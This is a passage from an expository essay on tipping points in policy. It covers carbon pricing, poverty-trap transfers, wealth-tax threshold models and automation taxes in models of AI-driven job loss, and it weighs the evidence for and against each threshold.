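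Defenders reply that the loops are well documented in the technologies that replace fossil fuels. Global Tipping Points' *Fast growth in renewable electricity supply drives social tipping* (2023) identifies the loop between cost and performance as the main driver of wind and solar power, and mentions social contagion as another. The same research programme maintains that solar and wind power have already passed tipping points worldwide, and that electric cars, batteries and heat pumps have done so in leading markets. These claims are strongest for solar panels and batteries, whose costs have fallen steeply as production has grown. But learning can also reduce costs smoothly, so the fall in costs doesn't establish that there was a threshold.

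A second reply is to use the term more strictly, as the 2026 synthesis by Abrams and colleagues does by requiring feedback, a threshold and persistence. By that standard, British coal has a clear threshold and persistence but weak evidence of feedback. Norway has a steep response to price and benefited from a worldwide learning loop, but its persistence without tax breaks remains unproven.

The planned repeal of Britain's tax is the best recent evidence that a temporary price policy can have a lasting effect. But the analyst Tom Cantillon warns in *Government to scrap Carbon Price Support* that British electricity exports will face EU carbon charges at the border if the tax ends before Britain links its emissions trading system to the EU's.

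The most important threshold in Britain was also the easiest to calculate, because it came from fuel prices and emission rates and didn't require estimating the strength of a social feedback loop. No comparable figure exists for the loops of learning, lobbying and public opinion.

### What the cases had in common

In both countries, officials could measure the cost gap. They could compare the running costs of coal and gas, or the showroom prices of electric and petrol cars, and estimate what tax would change which was cheaper. A tax on automation would be harder to set this way because the cost of replacing a worker with AI varies by task and keeps changing.

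Both also had a ready substitute. Britain's gas-fired power stations could generate more electricity without a new industry being built first. Misum's *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization in the UK*, a policy brief on Leroutier's study, notes that many European countries have enough idle gas capacity to replace coal. It adds that in several countries, a moderate carbon price may be enough to push coal out of the market because stricter environmental rules are already making it less competitive. Norway had to wait for its substitute, so its exemptions had a large effect only after carmakers elsewhere began to sell electric cars that ordinary drivers wanted.

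Finally, both governments kept the policy in place for years. Britain had planned for a total carbon price of £30 by 2020 but froze the tax at £18 after businesses complained. That rate will have lasted 13 years by the time it ends, long enough for every coal station to close. Norway kept its full exemption from value-added tax for more than two decades.

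## Transfers large enough to escape a poverty trap

Some economists think that many poor households are in a poverty trap, meaning they stay poor only because they own too little to earn a better living. If they are right, a single payment that lifted a household's assets past a threshold would have a permanent effect, while the effect of a slightly smaller payment would fade.

### Two loops and an S-shaped curve

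Two opposing feedback loops affect a household's stock of assets, such as animals, tools and land. Assets earn income, and the household can use part of it to buy more assets, which forms a reinforcing loop. But animals die, tools wear out and families sell belongings to buy food. The more a household owns, the more it loses in these ways, which forms a balancing loop.

Suppose a household's assets lose a fifth of their value every year, and it can spend $20 of its wages a year on replacing them. Its assets settle at $100, where the yearly loss is also $20. But with at least $500 in assets, it can own both a cow and the cart it needs to take milk to market, and can reinvest $200 a year. Its assets then grow towards $1,000. A household with $490 can't run the business, so its assets fall back towards $100.

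Economists draw this as a curve, with a household's current assets on the horizontal axis and its assets some years later on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal, so households gain assets where the curve is above it and lose them where the curve is below. In a trap, the curve is S-shaped. It starts above the diagonal, crosses below it at the low stable state, rises back above it at the threshold, and crosses below it again at the high stable state. (In the example, it jumps across the diagonal at $500.) The threshold is an unstable state, like the critical mass in the cycling town. The curve is steeper than the diagonal there, so by Richardson's rule the reinforcing loop dominates.

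Reinvestment alone does not create a trap. If each extra dollar of assets earns less than the one before, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, and the household returns to the same level of assets after any one-off transfer. In *Poverty Traps*, Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues (2026) therefore use the term only for cases with at least two stable states, the lower of which is absolute poverty. This can happen when people need an asset that they can't buy in small pieces or borrow to pay for.

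### Spreading a budget too thinly

Suppose a charity has $20,000 for 100 households like the one above, each with $100 of assets. If it gives every household $200, each reaches $300, which is still below the threshold, and falls back to about $121 after ten years. If it gives $400 to 50 households instead, each of those reaches $500 and has about $946 after ten years, while the other 50 still have $100 each.

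Larger payments can also waste money. Giving $800 to 25 households would cost the same as giving $400 to 50, but only half as many would escape. The best payment is the smallest one that lifts a household over the threshold, so the charity has to know where the threshold is. If it guesses too low and pays $390, nobody escapes.

This reason to concentrate the money depends on the threshold. If none of the households could start a business, both ways of dividing the $20,000 would leave the same total assets ten years later, and equal shares would be fairer.

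### Cows in rural Bangladesh

In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues looked for a threshold among very poor households in Bangladesh. The development organisation BRAC offered women a choice of assets worth about 9,045 taka, or $490 after adjusting for local prices, plus training and temporary support for living costs. About 91 per cent chose a cow. The researchers randomly selected 20 of 40 areas to receive the programme in 2007, while the others had to wait. They tracked about 6,000 households in all and followed the recipients for 11 years.

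Before the programme, most villagers owned either almost nothing or a great deal. The transfer moved more than 3,000 households into the nearly empty range between, so the researchers could see whether their assets then grew or shrank. They estimated the threshold at 9,309 taka ($504), including the value of the cow. With the cow, about two-thirds of recipients were above the threshold. Most of the others had owned nothing beforehand and were only about 300 taka ($16) short, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. Balboni and colleagues think that a cow often doesn't pay for itself without such extras.

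Over the next four years, households below the threshold lost 14 per cent of their assets on average, while those above it gained 16 per cent. The difference was largest close to the threshold, where households just below it lost roughly a quarter of their assets and those just above it gained about a fifth. After 11 years, the gap in assets between the two groups had grown by about 10,000 taka ($542). By then, the households above the threshold also consumed more than those below it, although they had consumed less in the second year, perhaps because they were saving.

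Balboni and colleagues also estimated that a transfer worth slightly more than 80 per cent of a person's average yearly consumption would have carried every household past the threshold, including those that started with nothing. They estimated that BRAC's typical first microloans, worth 18 to 30 per cent of that consumption, would have done so for fewer than 20 per cent of households.

They then modelled how the women would divide their time between wage work and livestock if they had as much capital as their richer neighbours. For the 2,283 households included, the gain would be about $16 million a year. Bringing them all to the threshold would require a one-off transfer of about $1 million, while realising the whole gain immediately would require $5.7 million. The cheaper option depends on the threshold, because the households would have to accumulate the remaining capital themselves.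 Adding so many cows could lower the price of milk, but even if income from livestock halved, the estimated gain would fall by 57 per cent and not disappear.

### Doubts about the threshold

Kraay and McKenzie (2014) had earlier concluded in *Do poverty traps exist?* that such traps are rare and largely limited to remote or otherwise disadvantaged areas. They thought location was a more likely trap than a lack of assets, and recommended helping people migrate. McKenzie later pointed out in Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that even the upper stable state in the Bangladesh study is only about $800, compared with $410 for the lower one, so households that escaped this trap would still be poor.

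According to Bandiera and colleagues, Arunachalam and Shenoy found smooth convergence in India. They tested whether the chance of losing income drops suddenly as households cross an income threshold, as it would with a poverty trap. If there is only one stable level, households with unusually high incomes have mostly been lucky and are more likely to lose income next. In data on 7,500 rural households over 30 years, they found no sudden drop. Households converged to a level that depended on caste and was three times as high for upper castes, and a one-off transfer would not change that level.

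Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, examined seven similar asset programmes in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and found no convincing evidence of a threshold in any of them. They also reanalysed the original Bangladesh data and confirmed that the programme had large average benefits, but raised two objections to the claimed threshold.

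One concern is that the threshold depends on how assets are measured. Balboni and colleagues analysed the logarithm of assets, after adding 1,000 taka to every household's total because some reported owning nothing. Suppose two households start with 10,000 taka each, then one rises to 25,000 and the other falls to zero. Their average rises to 12,500 taka, but on this logarithmic scale it falls to the equivalent of about 4,100. Karlan and colleagues found that without logarithms, average assets grew at every starting level. The threshold also disappeared when 100 taka was added instead of 1,000.

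Their other objection is that the threshold may reflect where people lived. The researchers had valued each household's cow at the local price, so households in areas with expensive cows looked richer. Among the 1,549 recipients who reported no other assets, the local price of a cow alone put 769 above the threshold and 780 below it. Areas with expensive cows also had less river erosion and better access to electricity, and poor households there accumulated assets faster even in villages that had not yet received the programme.

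Replying in *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) argue that the two scales suit different questions, since ordinary averages describe a household of average productivity and logarithms describe the median one. They also report that the threshold reappears if they assume that every household owns at least the cheapest asset found among poor households nearby. This reasonably answers the first objection, but the result then depends on an assumption about people who reported no assets.

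The second objection is harder to answer. The reply points out that Arunachalam and Shenoy's test rejects simple convergence both where cows were cheap and where they were expensive. But in Karlan and colleagues' analysis, the test rejects it only when they divide households into ten groups of equal size, not into bands of equal width. Random assignment also determined who received a cow but not who ended up above the threshold. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the programme worked than that 9,309 taka was a tipping point.

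### When households differ

Differences between places can produce an S-shaped curve even if nobody is trapped. Suppose household assets always return to $300 in remote villages and $900 in well-connected ones, and each household moves halfway there in four years. Among households that start with $450, nine in ten live in remote villages, so average assets fall to $405. Among those that start with $550, nine in ten live in well-connected villages, so the average rises to $695. A researcher who combined the villages would see a threshold near $500, but a transfer that lifted a remote household from $450 to $550 would have no lasting effect.

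Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a trapped minority because most households in the sample are gaining. Karlan and colleagues therefore do not claim to have ruled out traps, and they think some households do face a threshold.

Evidence from Ethiopian herders shows how a trap can apply to only some people. Bandiera and colleagues describe a study that followed 55 households for 17 years and found a threshold at 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd with which a family can migrate to better pastures. A later analysis of the same data found the trap only among herders of above-median ability. The others ended up with small herds however many cattle they started with.

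Edward Jee's *Traps and Transfers* allows for such differences across 27 randomised trials with 75,000 households. It finds signs of traps in 60 per cent of the studies but estimates that, on average, only 25 per cent of households in a study are trapped. Many more households own less than the threshold, but some are productive enough to save their way past it, and others would fall back even after a large transfer. These estimates depend on a model of how households save and invest, so they are less direct evidence than a comparison of households randomly given different amounts.

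### One-off and continuing transfers

In the earlier example, the household needs a one-off transfer of $400 to reach the threshold. Regular payments can also get it there by raising the amount it can invest each year, but they must exceed $80 a year, because with $500 in assets the household loses $100 of them a year and replaces only $20 from wages. Payments above $80 a year eliminate the low stable state, much as at a fold, while smaller payments only raise it, however long they last.

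| Transfer, if the household invests all of it | Household that can start a business at $500 | Household that can only earn wages |
|---|---|---|
| $200 once | Falls back towards $100 | Falls back towards $100 |
| $400 once | Grows towards $1,000 | Falls back towards $100 |
| $50 a year | Approaches $350 while payments last | Approaches $350 while payments last |
| $100 a year | Passes $500 in the eighth year, then grows towards $1,000 even if payments stop | Approaches $600 while payments last, then falls back |

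For the first household, paying $100 a year costs twice as much in total as the single payment, and even more if the family spends part of the money on food. For the second, no single payment permanently changes the household's assets. Bandiera and colleagues therefore recommend large one-off transfers for people in a trap and regular support for people with a single, low stable state. Regular support is still worthwhile even if it never leads to self-sustaining growth, because it lets people eat better.

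Smaller programmes have had limited lasting effects, but this does not establish a threshold, because a small transfer would have limited effects even if no threshold existed. IFPRI's *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (2026) reports that a low-cost programme in rural Ethiopia modestly increased savings and income from livestock, without sustained gains in consumption or food security. The programme also provided lighter support, so the size of the payment may not be the only reason for these results.

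*Can Cash Transfers Help Households Escape an Intergenerational Poverty Trap?* (Araujo, Bosch and Schady, 2017) compared children in Ecuador whose families had narrowly qualified for cash transfers with children whose families had narrowly missed out. Ten years later, the transfers had raised secondary school completion by only 1 to 2 percentage points, from about 75 per cent.

Governments rarely know which households are trapped. Even with 11 years of data, Balboni and colleagues say they cannot identify which of the families they studied were trapped or where they live. A government that replaced regular support with a single large payment would therefore put at risk households that have no higher stable state to reach. It could instead make the large payment first and keep regular support available to those whose assets shrink again, but then it could not fix its budget in advance.

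## Wealth taxes and the concentration of wealth

People who own a great deal may find it easy to get more, while a wealth tax takes away some of their wealth each year. In a simple model of these two feedback loops, it is easy to calculate the tax rate at which one overtakes the other.

### The yard-sale model

The calculation starts from the yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002. People meet in random pairs and trade. In each trade, a small, fixed fraction of the poorer trader's wealth changes hands, and a fair coin flip determines who gains it.

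Wealth piles up under these rules even though each trade is fair on average. Suppose Ann owns $100, Bob owns $1,000, and they stake a fifth of Ann's wealth on each trade. If she loses and then wins, she goes from $100 to $80 to $96. If she wins and then loses, she goes to $120 and then to $96. Either way, Bob gains $4. On average Ann still has $100 after two trades, because two wins in a row would take her to $144. But long runs of wins are rare, so most people get poorer while a few grow rich. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) proves that one person almost surely ends up with everything, and adds that any wealth tax, however small, prevents this total concentration.

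The rich also have advantages that a fair coin leaves out, such as better lawyers, more lobbyists and cheaper loans. Modellers call this wealth-attained advantage and represent it by weighting the coin in favour of the richer trader. The form of the weighting affects whether wealth concentrates suddenly or gradually. An earlier model gave the richer trader the same edge in every trade, and wealth jumped to total concentration once that edge passed a critical value. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2017) made the edge proportional to the gap in wealth between the traders, and concentration then rose gradually from zero.

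### A threshold for the wealth tax

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derived an equation for the share of all wealth that the richest hold. Boghosian and Börgers (2023), in *ODE models of wealth concentration and taxation*, write it as

dw/dt = g w(1 − w) − r w

Here w is the share of wealth held by the richest, g is the rate at which their wealth attracts more wealth, and r is the rate of the wealth tax. "The richest" means one person or a tiny group, not the top tenth of the population. The equation includes the factor 1 − w because the richest can only gain what others still own. It is the same equation as for cycling that spreads one to one, with g replacing the rate of persuasion and r replacing the rate of giving up.

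The long-run share of wealth held by the richest is 1 − r/g if the tax rate r is below g, and zero if it is above. If g is 4 per cent a year, a 3 per cent tax leaves them with 25 per cent of all wealth, a 3.9 per cent tax leaves them with 2.5 per cent, and a 4.1 per cent tax leaves them with nothing. The feedback loop that dominates when their share is near zero changes between 3.9 and 4.1 per cent, but their long-run share barely differs because the threshold is transcritical.

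It also takes centuries to arrive. Near the threshold, a small share grows or shrinks only at the rate g − r, which is 0.1 per cent a year at either of those tax rates. If the richest start with 25 per cent, the equation gives these shares:

| Wealth tax | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 36.6 per cent | 44.0 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
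| 3.9 per cent | 17.4 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 4.1 per cent | 16.0 per cent | 11.6 per cent | Zero |
| 5 per cent | 10.9 per cent | 5.6 per cent | Zero |

Raising the tax from 2 to 3 per cent does not cross the threshold, but it lowers the share after 50 years by 11.6 percentage points. Raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 per cent crosses the threshold and lowers the share by 1.4 points. Below the threshold, each extra point of tax lowers the long-run share by 25 points. A government in this model would therefore gain little from knowing exactly where the threshold is.

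A society could also cross the threshold by reducing g, and Boghosian and Börgers suggest limiting lobbying to do this. A progressive wealth tax, whose rate rises with the richest's share of total wealth, w, has the same threshold as a flat tax because only the starting rate matters when w is near zero. But when the starting rate is too low to eliminate that share, the progressive tax leaves the richest with less than a flat tax would. If the rate starts at 3 per cent and rises by 0.12 points for every percentage point of total wealth they hold, they end up with about 6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under a flat 3 per cent tax.

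### Why an income tax does not flip the loop

Boghosian and Börgers model a flat income tax as a fraction θ of whatever the richest gain:

dw/dt = (1 − θ) g w(1 − w)

An income tax slows the reinforcing loop but doesn't add an opposing drain. With g at 4 per cent and no tax, the richest take 115 years to go from owning 1 per cent of all wealth to owning half. An income tax of 50 per cent doubles that to 230 years, but their share still approaches 100 per cent. Their share also approaches 100 per cent under a progressive income tax, as long as the tax always leaves them some of their gains.

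Wealth and income taxes differ because a wealth tax can take more than the whole gain. A fortune that grows by 4 per cent and loses 4.1 per cent to tax shrinks. An income tax could do that only at a rate above 100 per cent. Such rates are rare, but Boghosian and Börgers recall that the Swedish children's author Astrid Lindgren complained in 1976 of a marginal rate of 102 per cent.

*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) reports the same result for the yard-sale model itself. Even a tax that falls only on people who have gained, with the revenue shared equally, does not prevent wealth from concentrating.

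However, the result that an income tax can never prevent oligarchy holds only if nothing else reduces large fortunes. If a wealth tax is already in place, an income tax lowers the threshold from g to (1 − θ)g, so with a 50 per cent income tax, a wealth tax just over 2 per cent is enough. Large fortunes also shrink when heirs divide them or owners give money away. If these losses were 1 per cent a year, an income tax above 75 per cent would flip the loop without any wealth tax.

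### How much depends on the model

The threshold looks precise because the equation is simple. Boghosian and Börgers acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary to make the advantage of the richest proportional to their share. They suggest as an exercise that readers make it proportional to the square of the share instead:

dw/dt = g w²(1 − w) − r w

The resulting equation is the same as the one for cycling that spreads through groups, so the threshold becomes a fold at r = g/4. With g at 4 per cent, raising the tax from 0.99 to 1.01 per cent would eventually reduce the richest's share of all wealth from 55 per cent to zero. The change would be extremely slow because every rate is a hundredth of its value in the cycling town. The fall from 55 to 45 per cent would take about 1,600 years, compared with 16 for cycling.

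The yard-sale model also assumes that anyone can trade with anyone. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a proof by Börgers and Greengard that, in many versions where people trade only with their neighbours in a network, no single person ends up with everything. Wealth instead concentrates locally, and no two of the rich people are neighbours. A country could then have many local oligarchs, which a model with a single national oligarch would not represent.

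Measuring g is harder still. Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, fitted a version of the model that allows for debt to household surveys from 14 European countries, conducted from 2008 to 2010. They concluded that all 14 were close to the threshold. The advantage parameter was smaller than the redistribution parameter in the Netherlands and larger in the other 13 countries, where the ratios imply that the richest would hold between 1 per cent (Slovenia) and 17 per cent (Portugal) of wealth.

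A government cannot use these fits to set a tax rate. The parameters are rates per transaction, and nobody knows how many of the model's transactions correspond to a real year. The redistribution parameter covers everything that moves wealth towards the average, and Polk and Boghosian distinguish it from taxation. The data are also weakest for the very rich, where the threshold matters most, because few of them report their wealth in surveys. In many of the countries, most of the model's error was among the richest. Above all, fitting the model means assuming it is right, so the fits are not evidence that real economies have such a threshold.

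A country past the threshold can still be unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. The Netherlands is past the threshold, but its fitted Gini was 0.65, higher than in six of the 13 countries that are not.

Finally, the model holds total wealth constant. Polk and Boghosian cite earlier work showing that growth does not change the long-run distribution if it adds the same amount or the same percentage to everyone's wealth. But growth may favour the rich. Suppose total wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the richest receive a tenth of the new wealth, however much they already own. This adds 0.02(0.1 − w) to the equation for dw/dt. With g at 4 per cent, the richest then end up with 8.9 per cent of wealth under a 3.9 per cent tax and 8.2 per cent under a 4.1 per cent tax. The threshold disappears because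 new wealth keeps reaching the richest at any tax rate. AI could have this effect if much of the wealth it created went to a few owners from the start.

### When wealth erodes the tax

Work by Boghosian and colleagues suggests that the tax rate, treated as fixed so far, may change as wealth shifts. In their model, an oligarch's long-run share depends only on the ratio of the tax to the advantage, not on the outcome of any particular trade. They think this may explain why very rich people give little attention to individual transactions but lobby hard against progressive, capital gains and inheritance taxes.

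In another exercise, Boghosian and Börgers make the effective tax rate fall as the richest's share of wealth, w, rises. In their simplest case the effective rate is r(1 − w), where r is the nominal rate, so a 4 per cent tax collects only 2 per cent a year once the richest own half of everything. The threshold stays at r = g, which is 4 per cent here, but the outcome now jumps from the richest owning everything below it to owning nothing above it. They also suggest r(1 − w²), which represents oligarchs who get good at fighting the tax only after they have become very rich. In that case the outcome changes continuously again.

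A steeper version, r(1 − w)², is not in their paper but shows how delay could matter:

dw/dt = g w(1 − w) − r(1 − w)² w

With g at 4 per cent and r at 5 per cent, the richest group's gains equal the tax when the group holds 20 per cent of all wealth. Its wealth then grows by 3.2 per cent a year before tax, and the tax, weakened from 5 per cent, takes the same amount. This balance is unstable. At a 15 per cent share, the tax takes 3.6 per cent against a gain of 3.4, and the group's share shrinks to zero. At 25 per cent, the tax takes 2.8 per cent against a gain of 3.0, and the group eventually owns everything.

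| Effective tax rate | Long-run share at r = 3 per cent | At r = 3.9 per cent | At r = 4.1 per cent | At r = 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 25 per cent | 2.5 per cent | Zero | Zero |
| r(1 − w²) | 33 per cent | 2.6 per cent | Zero | Zero |
| r(1 − w) | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | Zero | Zero |
| r(1 − w)² | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | Zero if they start below 2.4 per cent, otherwise 100 per cent | Zero if they start below 20 per cent, otherwise 100 per cent |

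In the steepest version, the tax has to exceed g/(1 − w) to reverse the concentration, so the longer a government waits, the higher the rate it needs. If the richest start with 1 per cent of wealth and pay no tax in the meantime, the required rate is just over 4.04 per cent today, 4.3 per cent after 50 years, 6.2 per cent after 100 years and about 20 per cent after 150 years. The part above 4 per cent doubles every 17 years. Once the richest own everything, the effective tax is zero at any legal rate, so no rate can reverse the concentration.

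Whether the harm from delay can be undone therefore depends on how quickly wealth buys influence over tax law, which none of these papers measures. The calculation also leaves out opposition from everyone else, which might grow as wealth becomes more concentrated and would make the erosion less steep.

### When the wealthy leave

Rich people can also escape a wealth tax by moving abroad, and each departure may encourage others. Frøseth (2026), in *Tax Migration as Social Contagion*, models this with

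dn/dt = ℓ e^(κn) (1 − n) − ρ n

where n is the share of the very rich who have left and ρ is the rate at which emigrants return. The push rate ℓ is the yearly rate at which residents would leave if nobody had gone before them. It rises with the tax, and also with recent tax increases, political hostility to wealth and fear of a future exit tax. The number κ measures how strongly past departures encourage new ones.

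Emigration rises smoothly with the push rate if κ is below 4, but there is a fold if κ is above 4. In Frøseth's illustration, κ is 6 and a tenth of emigrants return each year. As the push rate rises towards 0.75 per cent a year, the share living abroad climbs to about 21 per cent. Just above that rate, the low state vanishes and the share rises towards about 96 per cent. To bring people back, the government would have to get the push rate below 0.33 per cent, so undoing the last tax increase would not be enough. A wealth tax high enough to stop concentration could therefore cause most of the people it was meant to tax to emigrate.

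Frøseth applies the model to Norway, which raised its wealth tax in 2022. The emigration rate among the wealthy rose from 0.2 per cent to over 2 per cent. In 2022, 254 people with more than 10 million kroner left, while a standard estimate of how wealthy people respond to such taxes would have predicted about 15 extra departures. Many of the emigrants knew each other as relatives, colleagues or business partners, and most went to the same few low-tax parts of Switzerland.

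This looks like contagion, but a change in tax rules could also explain it. Until late November 2022, Norway's exit tax on unrealised gains lapsed if the emigrant stayed away for five years without selling. The government then abolished that rule, which gave people a reason to hurry regardless of what their friends did. Frøseth concedes that the data cannot establish the strength of contagion and are consistent with none. So nobody has found the model's fold in Norway. Ties to a place can also outweigh tax. Frøseth cites research showing that American millionaires move between states less often than other Americans (2.4 against 2.9 per cent a year), although some states have no income tax.

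In the model, an exit tax discourages departures once it is law but speeds them up while politicians are only talking about it. A government planning a wealth tax would therefore do better to pass an exit tax first, and this order may matter more than the precise rate.

### Taxing stocks and flows after automation

Unlike the papers on the yard-sale model and on emigration, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) discusses AI's effect on wealth. It simulates 2,000 people while the share of tasks that machines perform rises from half to about 95 per cent. Wealth concentrates because some people persistently earn higher returns than others, not because of a weighted coin, so the simulation is a partly independent check on the comparison between wealth and income taxes.

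It points the same way. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth ends at about 0.63. A 30 per cent income tax that funds a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a 2 per cent wealth tax lowers it to 0.15. Most of the effect comes from the first percentage point:

| Wealth tax | Gini coefficient for wealth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| 1 per cent | 0.19 |
| 2 per cent | 0.15 |
| 3 per cent | 0.17 |
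| 5 per cent | 0.17 |

The simulated taxpayers hide some assets and move others abroad. With a 5 per cent wealth tax, 7.6 per cent of household wealth is offshore, but including it hardly changes the Gini coefficient. Wossnig based these responses on published estimates and did not include the kind of contagion Frøseth describes.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The simulated tax transfers company shares to the state at book value, with no fall in prices and no trouble finding buyers, and Wossnig treats the results as an upper limit. The results also vary widely between versions of the model. In a later version, which has a separate AI sector with domestic owners, a 5 per cent wealth tax lowers the Gini only from about 0.60 to about 0.54.

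The simulation provides little support for a tipping point. The capital stock stabilizes under every policy Wossnig tested. Public debt can grow uncontrollably, but only when the government promises a basic income that its taxes don't cover. The later the wealth tax begins, the higher inequality ends up, and the extra inequality grows more than proportionally with the delay. That result comes partly from earlier runs of the model, and Wossnig does not report a date after which the tax stops working.

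A wealth tax also has to reach whoever owns the wealth. In Wossnig's model of a country that imports its AI, such as Britain, about 13 per cent of output leaves each year as licence fees to a foreign company. A tax on residents' wealth doesn't apply to that money, and the company uses it to buy about 69 per cent of the country's capital. A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue inside the country reduces this share to 51 per cent. Both figures assume that the company spends its fees only on assets in that country. If it took all the money home, its stake would fall to zero, but the country would also produce about a quarter less.

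## Automation taxes and transfers in models of AI-driven job loss

After machines have replaced workers, a wealth tax takes back some of the AI owners' gains, whereas an automation tax affects a firm's earlier decision to replace them. In several economic models of AI-driven job loss, how workers fare depends on a single number, and a tax could switch the outcome only if it changes that number.

### The layoff trap

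A firm that replaces some of its workers with AI saves on wages, but those workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales are other firms'. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which this leads firms to automate so much that their own profits fall.

In the model, N identical firms each choose what share α of their tasks to hand over to AI. Each automated task saves a firm

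s = w − c

where w is the wage for the task and c is what AI charges for it. The industry loses sales of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

for each automated task. Here η is the share of the lost wage that a displaced worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If the wage is 1, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of it and workers spend half their income on these products, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

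The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so each bears only ℓ/N of the sales it destroys. Tasks also get harder to automate as a firm works through them, which the model represents with an integration cost of kα for the next task. A firm keeps automating until the saving no longer covers these two costs:

s = ℓ/N + kα, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could commit to a common rate, they would count the whole loss ℓ and choose the lower rate (s − ℓ)/k.

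Suppose there are ten firms, AI costs 0.3 per task and k is 1. For each task it automates, a firm saves 0.7 and loses 0.035 in sales, so it automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks. The firms' combined profits would be highest at 35 per cent. Workers end up with 53 per cent of their original income, compared with about 75 per cent at the lower rate. Automation also adds less to the firms' profits, 0.012 per original task instead of 0.061.

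A tax τ on each automated task reduces the saving, so α becomes (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k. To bring the firms down to the rate that is best for them jointly, the tax has to equal the part of the loss that each firm ignores:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With ten firms this is 0.315, or nearly a third of the wage. It rises with the number of firms, from 0.175 with two to almost 0.35 with a hundred, because a firm with more rivals ignores more of the harm it causes. A monopolist needs no tax because it bears the whole loss itself.

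### Which policies change the number of layoffs

A universal basic income (an equal, unconditional payment to everyone) raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't change the incentive to automate or the automation rate. A tax on capital income doesn't change the rate either, because a firm that keeps 70 per cent of its profits still earns most at the automation rate that maximizes its pre-tax profits.

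Benefits that go only to displaced workers do lower ℓ, but they don't save jobs. If these workers recover 60 per cent of their wages instead of 30, ℓ falls from 0.35 to 0.2. The firms then automate slightly more, because each layoff reduces their sales by less. Since each layoff does less harm, the automation rate that is best for the firms jointly also rises, from 35 to 50 per cent.

| Policy (ten firms, AI cost 0.3, k = 1) | Tasks that firms automate | Rate that maximises joint profits |
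|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Universal basic income | 66.5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 30 per cent tax on profits | 66.5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Displaced workers recover 60 per cent of their wages | 68 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Firms share half their profits with workers | 65.5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Five of the ten firms agree on a limit | 52.5 per cent in those five, 66.5 in the rest | 35 per cent |
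| Tax of 0.315 per automated task | 35 per cent | 35 per cent |

The agreement among five firms would probably not last, since each could earn more by breaking it. A basic income could backfire slightly if new firms can enter the industry, because it raises profits and so attracts entrants, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy only by whether it corrects this one distortion. A basic income still protects people's living standards, and they regard it as a complement to the automation tax.

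### A switch without a loop

As long as integration costs something, automation falls smoothly as the tax rises. It becomes all or nothing only if k is zero, which makes the last task as easy to automate as the first. With k = 0, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.8, ℓ = 0.35 and ten firms, each automated task earns a firm 0.2 − 0.035 = 0.165 before tax. Firms therefore automate every task if the tax is below 0.165 and no tasks if it is above. Lowering the AI cost to 0.3 raises this threshold to 0.665.

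| Tax per automated task | Tasks automated at k = 0.5 | At k = 0.1 | At k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.10 | 13 per cent | 65 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.16 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.17 | Zero | Zero | Zero |

Automation falls from full to zero over a range of taxes exactly k wide. If integration were very cheap, a policymaker raising the tax through that range would therefore see an almost abrupt drop in automation; otherwise, the decline would be gradual.

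Even the abrupt version is not a tipping point. The model is a one-shot game in which all firms choose simultaneously, so the tax switches their incentive but no feedback loop develops over time. In Granovetter's riot model, each person who joins can lead others to join, but here one firm's automation doesn't lead others to automate. A rival's layoffs reduce a firm's profit by the same amount whatever the firm does, so its best choice stays the same. The model also has no hysteresis, because firms facing the same choice again would go back to automating if the government repealed the tax.

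Two extensions of the model add feedback. In one, layoffs lower wages, which reduces the saving from the next layoff and so forms a balancing loop. If the wage in the all-or-nothing example fell from 1 to 0.9, the switching tax would fall from 0.165 to about 0.07, so a tax of 0.10, too low to stop automation at the old wage, would stop it at the new one. Workers would keep their jobs, but only by earning little more than the machine costs. In the other extension, AI also produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then automates more because it hopes to take sales from its rivals, but the gains cancel out when all the firms do the same.

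Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that in an economy with many industries, layoffs in one would reduce spending in all the others and start a downward spiral. Their model doesn't include this reinforcing loop, because lower demand in the model reduces prices and profits without causing further layoffs. The spiral would sustain itself only if each layoff led to at least one more, and they do not estimate whether it would.

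The result also depends on where the savings go. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. The distortion would disappear if they spent at least a fraction ℓ/s of their profits on them. That fraction is one half at an AI cost of 0.3, but 1.75 at a cost of 0.8, which is more than all of their profits. A single-industry model also treats money that owners spend or invest elsewhere as lost, though it would create sales for someone.

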